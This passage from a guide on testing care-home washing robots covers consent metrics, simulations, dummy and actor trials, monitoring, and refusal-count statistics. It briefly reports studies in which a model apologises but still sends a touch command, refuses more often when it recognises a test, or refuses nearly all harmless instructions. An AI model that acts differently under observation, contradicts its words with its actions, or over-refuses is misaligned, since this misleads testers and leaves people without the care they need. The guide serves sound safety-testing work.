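Studies that rely on volunteers can underrepresent people who would refuse a robot's touch. Suppose 20 of the 100 residents in a care home would refuse. If half of the other 80 volunteer for a study but only two of the 20 do, fewer than 5% of the 42 participants would refuse, compared with 20% of the home's residents. Telling potential volunteers less about the study only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues didn't mention touch when they recruited people to meet Cody, but they did mention a robot, which they note probably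 put off people who dislike robots.

Researchers also exclude many of the people who need care most. The older adults in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* came from lists of past research participants. They were healthy, and none was frail or had a cognitive impairment. More than half had already met a robot.

Counting who accepts a touch can also hide how people feel about it. After Cody wiped everyone's arm a second time, the average score for positive feelings fell from 27.6 to 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. Chen and colleagues think this was probably because the procedure took about 45 minutes, with a lot of waiting and questionnaires. They may be right, but no group did all the waiting without a second touch, so the experiment can't separate boredom from dislike of the touch. A study that reported only how many people accepted the touch would have shown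 100% acceptance both times and no change in mood. The walkers in Heidelberg also reported that they accepted the robot's touch, but physical measurements showed slightly more stress than before they met the robot, perhaps only because walking with it was exciting.

Another difficulty is that laboratory researchers need participants' consent, so they often announce the touch beforehand or have participants touch the robot first, which changes how people experience it (Arnold and Scheutz, *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, 2018). Arnold and Scheutz avoided this by showing 332 people videos of a robot helping someone at a computer. In some versions, the robot touched the person's back without warning. Viewers had slightly more confidence in the robot's skills when it did so, rating it 3.79 out of 5 compared with 3.55. These ratings measure only what onlookers think of the robot, so a manufacturer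 couldn't use them to show that the person being touched didn't mind.

A consent test has to include many planned refusals, and researchers who later run a trial with residents have to report everyone who declined to take part.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Refusals, silences and unclear answers that the robot followed with contact ÷ all refusals, silences and unclear answers |
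| False refusal rate | Clear yeses after which the robot asked again or left the task undone ÷ all clear yeses |
| Contacts outside scope | Touches in a place, for a purpose or at a time that the person hadn't agreed to, per 100 washes |
| Time from withdrawal to loss of contact | Time from the start of the person's word or movement until the robot is no longer touching her |
| Force after withdrawal | Highest force on the person during that time |
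| Repeat requests after a no | Number of times the robot asks for the same contact again in that session, including rewordings |

Testers should report clear refusals separately from silences and unclear answers, because a robot may handle one well and the others badly. They should also count any contact that begins before the person answers, even if they then say yes.

Both error rates are necessary, because a robot that never touches anyone has a false acceptance rate of zero but would leave residents unwashed. One small medical model in Nakao and Takemoto's study came close to this. It refused 7.0% of harmless instructions before they added the reminder to behave responsibly, and 96.3% after.

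A robot's slowest stopping time matters more than its average. Suppose a robot lets go in half a second in nine tests, but holds the tenth person for six seconds after they ask to be let go. The average is 1.05 seconds, which sounds acceptable despite the six-second delay. If a robot is lifting someone, testers should measure the time until the person reaches the safe state instead of the time until the robot lets go.

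Testers also need to establish what the person meant. An actor's instructions specify this in advance. With a resident, a member of staff can ask her afterwards whether she wanted the touch and whether she ever wanted it to stop. If testers used the robot's own record as the correct answer, they would miss every refusal that it misheard.

### Scripted dialogues and simulation

The cheapest tests use only the robot's software. Testers feed it typed and recorded answers and check what it would do next. The scripts should include all the difficult kinds of answer, such as jokes, "mm-hm", a daughter answering for her mother, consent that depends on a condition that later stops being true, and "please don't" said over the noise of a running tap. The recordings should include people with slurred speech, because typed answers don't test whether the speech recogniser can understand them.

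A computer can run thousands of these dialogues overnight, so testers can repeat them after every software update. The dialogues can expose faulty logic, such as software that still treats a standing consent as valid after the person has cancelled it, but they can't show that the arm will move accordingly. Sun and colleagues found a gap between text and action, so testers should use the same software that will control the robot and score the commands it sends to the arm. If the software apologises and then sends a command to start wiping, it fails. Sun and colleagues also warn that a model may refuse more often when it recognises a test. Mixing the person's refusals with ordinary conversation and plenty of yeses makes the test harder to recognise.

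Simulation adds a virtual robot and a virtual person. It is particularly useful for testing withdrawal of consent, because the person can say "stop" at every point in a movement. If a lift takes 20 seconds, testers can run it 200 times, with the person saying "stop" a tenth of a second later each time, and check that the robot always puts her down safely. Simulation can also reveal touches she hasn't consented to, such as the robot's elbow pressing on her stomach whenever the robot reaches for her far arm.

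How well simulated results match those from a real robot depends on what they measure. In Sun and colleagues' study, the models' refusal rates were 18% on the real robot and 19% in simulation when they controlled the position of the gripper, but 41% and 31% when they controlled the joints directly. Friction, wet skin and frightened movements are harder to simulate. A simulated person also refuses only in the ways that a programmer thought of.

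### Dummies and actors

An instrumented dummy gives the most exact measurements of how quickly a robot stops touching someone. It needs pressure sensors under its skin, a loudspeaker in its head and a motor that can pull its arm away. Testers play "stop" through the loudspeaker and use the dummy's sensors to measure how long the pressure takes to disappear. They can repeat this with a tap running, with the network down and during a power cut, and they can let a failure continue without hurting anyone. They shouldn't rely on the robot's own sensors, because the same fault could delay the stop and corrupt the record of it.

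A dummy makes the same sound and movement every time. It can't hesitate, say yes in a miserable voice or change its mind for no obvious reason, so the next stage needs people.

Actors can refuse hundreds of times without anyone overriding a real refusal. Each actor draws a card that the robot's operators can't see. It might instruct her to say yes and pull her arm away after three seconds, to say "I suppose so" and turn towards the wall, to say nothing, or to refuse twice in different words. Some cards must instruct her simply to say yes, so that the test also measures how often the robot mistakes consent for refusal and the operators don't come to expect a no.

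The actors have to agree beforehand that the robot may touch them by mistake. They also need a way to refuse for real, since "stop" is part of the script. A code word such as "red" can end the trial at once, with a person holding the emergency stop in case the robot doesn't respond. For intimate areas, the robot should stop a few centimetres above the clothing, and testers should count any movement closer than that as a contact.

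Tests with actors show whether the robot copes when people change their minds and whether it pesters them. But actors tend to speak clearly, can get out of bed and know that their answers have no real consequences. Nobody should ask them to imitate the effects of a stroke or cerebral palsy. Paid testers who live with these conditions will make the test more realistic, and will probably find faults that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

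### Trials with intended users

The first residents to try the robot should be able to say no and pull away easily. They should have a carer beside them and another way to get washed that morning. Someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer should ask them to take part. The researchers should record how many people they approached, how many declined, and how many withdrew from the trial or refused a particular wash. People who may lack the capacity to consent need further legal and ethical safeguards before they can join, and a trial that leaves them out can't justify using the robot with them.

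A supervised trial can show whether residents understand the questions, whether they feel able to refuse, and whether the robot asks so often that they give up. It can also reveal that a resident wanted to stop but didn't say so, which tests with a dummy or an actor can't.

It can't produce many refusals, however. Suppose 20 residents each have 15 baths with ten questions, and they refuse a tenth of the time:

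20 × 15 × 10 × 0.1 = 300 refusals

That trial is large and expensive, and it yields no more refusals than a few days of testing with actors. Researchers can't make up for the shortage of refusals by encouraging residents to refuse for practice and then watching whether the robot touches them. Residents who want to practise refusing should do it with the robot's arm out of reach.

### Monitoring in service

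Some failures are so rare that they will appear only after months of use. The care home should count every stop, every complaint and every time a carer steps in. These counts still miss the most important error, a refusal misheard as a yes, because the robot logs it as an ordinary yes. Someone needs to check a random sample of yeses each month, either by listening to recordings of residents who have agreed to be recorded or by having a carer watch the wash.

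Refusals may fall because the robot has become better at its job, because residents have learned that refusing is pointless, or because a software update has made the robot worse at detecting "no". Talking to residents away from the robot can help staff work out which explanation is right. Staff should also look at each resident's results separately.

Azeem and colleagues treat a single dangerous failure as a reason to pause, find the cause and test again. This is a good rule for a robot that touches someone after they have clearly refused. It will sometimes take a mostly reliable robot out of use for a week, which inconveniences the residents who like it, but until someone finds the cause, nobody knows whether the robot will soon touch someone against their will again.

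### How many refusals are enough

Suppose a robot goes through 300 refusals without touching anyone. Its true false acceptance rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance of a perfect result is:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)^(number of refusals)

If a robot touches people after 1% of refusals, its chance of getting through 300 refusals without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect result over 300 refusals therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under about 1%. Dividing three by the number of refusals gives a quick estimate of this limit. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals with no failures.

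If testers want to allow for an occasional failure, they need more refusals to support the same claim:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 refusals | 475 | 630 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 refusals | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many refusals to test and how many failures to allow. Otherwise, they could add trials after each failure until the result looks good. A strict test can also reject a good robot. A robot that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 refusals.

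Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people refuse. In the care home imagined earlier, with ten refusals a day, a rate of 1% would allow about 36 unconsented contacts a year, and 0.1% would allow three or four. At two minutes each, 3,000 trials with actors would take 100 hours. A manufacturer that plans to sell thousands of robots can afford this, but a single care home probably can't.

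The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 refusals from the same ten actors are not. If the robot understands an actor's first "no", it will probably understand her next 29. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (refusals per person − 1) × similarity

Similarity is 0 if one person's results are unrelated to each other and 1 if they are always the same. If it is 0.1 and ten actors refuse 30 times each, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 300 refusals are worth only about 77 independent ones, so if the robot respects all of them, the test supports a claim that it ignores under about 4% of refusals. With 60 actors refusing five times each, the design effect is 1.4 and the same result supports a claim of under about 1.4%. It is therefore better to recruit more actors than to have each one refuse more times.

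Dividing the refusals into types leaves less evidence about each type. If the 300 consist of 50 spoken refusals, 50 silences, 50 pushes and so on, the failure rate for pushes could still be as high as about 6% after a perfect result. The same applies to individuals. A robot that recognises Mrs Evans's "no" in 20 out of 20 practice answers could still miss up to 14% of her refusals, so that result doesn't justify leaving her alone with the robot.

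### A sample acceptance sheet

The sheet below covers one task by one washing robot running one software version. The robot wipes and dries a resident's forearm from wrist to elbow, moving the cloth at no more than 4 cm per second, while she lies in bed with a carer in the room. The pass marks are suggestions, not requirements from any standard, and the results are invented.

| Test | Amount | Pass mark | Result |
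|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted refusals, silences and unclear answers | 3,000 | No command to touch | 0, pass |
| Simulated withdrawals at different moments | 1,000 | Safe state every time | 1,000, pass |
| Dummy says "stop", half the time with the tap running | 300 | Contact ends within 1.5 seconds every time | Slowest 1.3 seconds, pass |
| Dummy pulls its arm away | 300 | Contact ends within 0.5 seconds every time | Slowest 0.4 seconds, pass |
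| Force after withdrawal, in both dummy tests | 600 | Never above 3 newtons | Highest 2.8 newtons, pass |
| Refusals by 60 actors | 300 | No contact | 1 contact, fail |
| Clear yeses by the same actors | 300 | No more than 15 false refusals | 11, pass |
| Contacts outside scope, in all actor trials | 600 | None | 0, pass |
| Repeat requests after a no, in all actor refusals | 300 | None | 0, pass |
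| Supervised washes with 12 residents | 60 | No contact without a yes, and a record of everyone who declined | Not started |

The care home shouldn't accept this robot or begin the trial with residents yet. The robot respected 299 of 300 refusals, or 99.7%, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%, even if the 300 trials were fully independent.

The testers also need to find out what caused the failure. In this example, an actor said "I'd rather not" while a television was on, and the software transcribed this as "I'd rather now". The manufacturer could make the robot ask for a plain yes or no, and require a second signal whenever the room is noisy. The manufacturer should then repeat the scripted dialogues and the dummy tests, because the change might have slowed the robot's response to "stop". The actors' test has to start over, with 300 new refusals and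 the television on for some of them.
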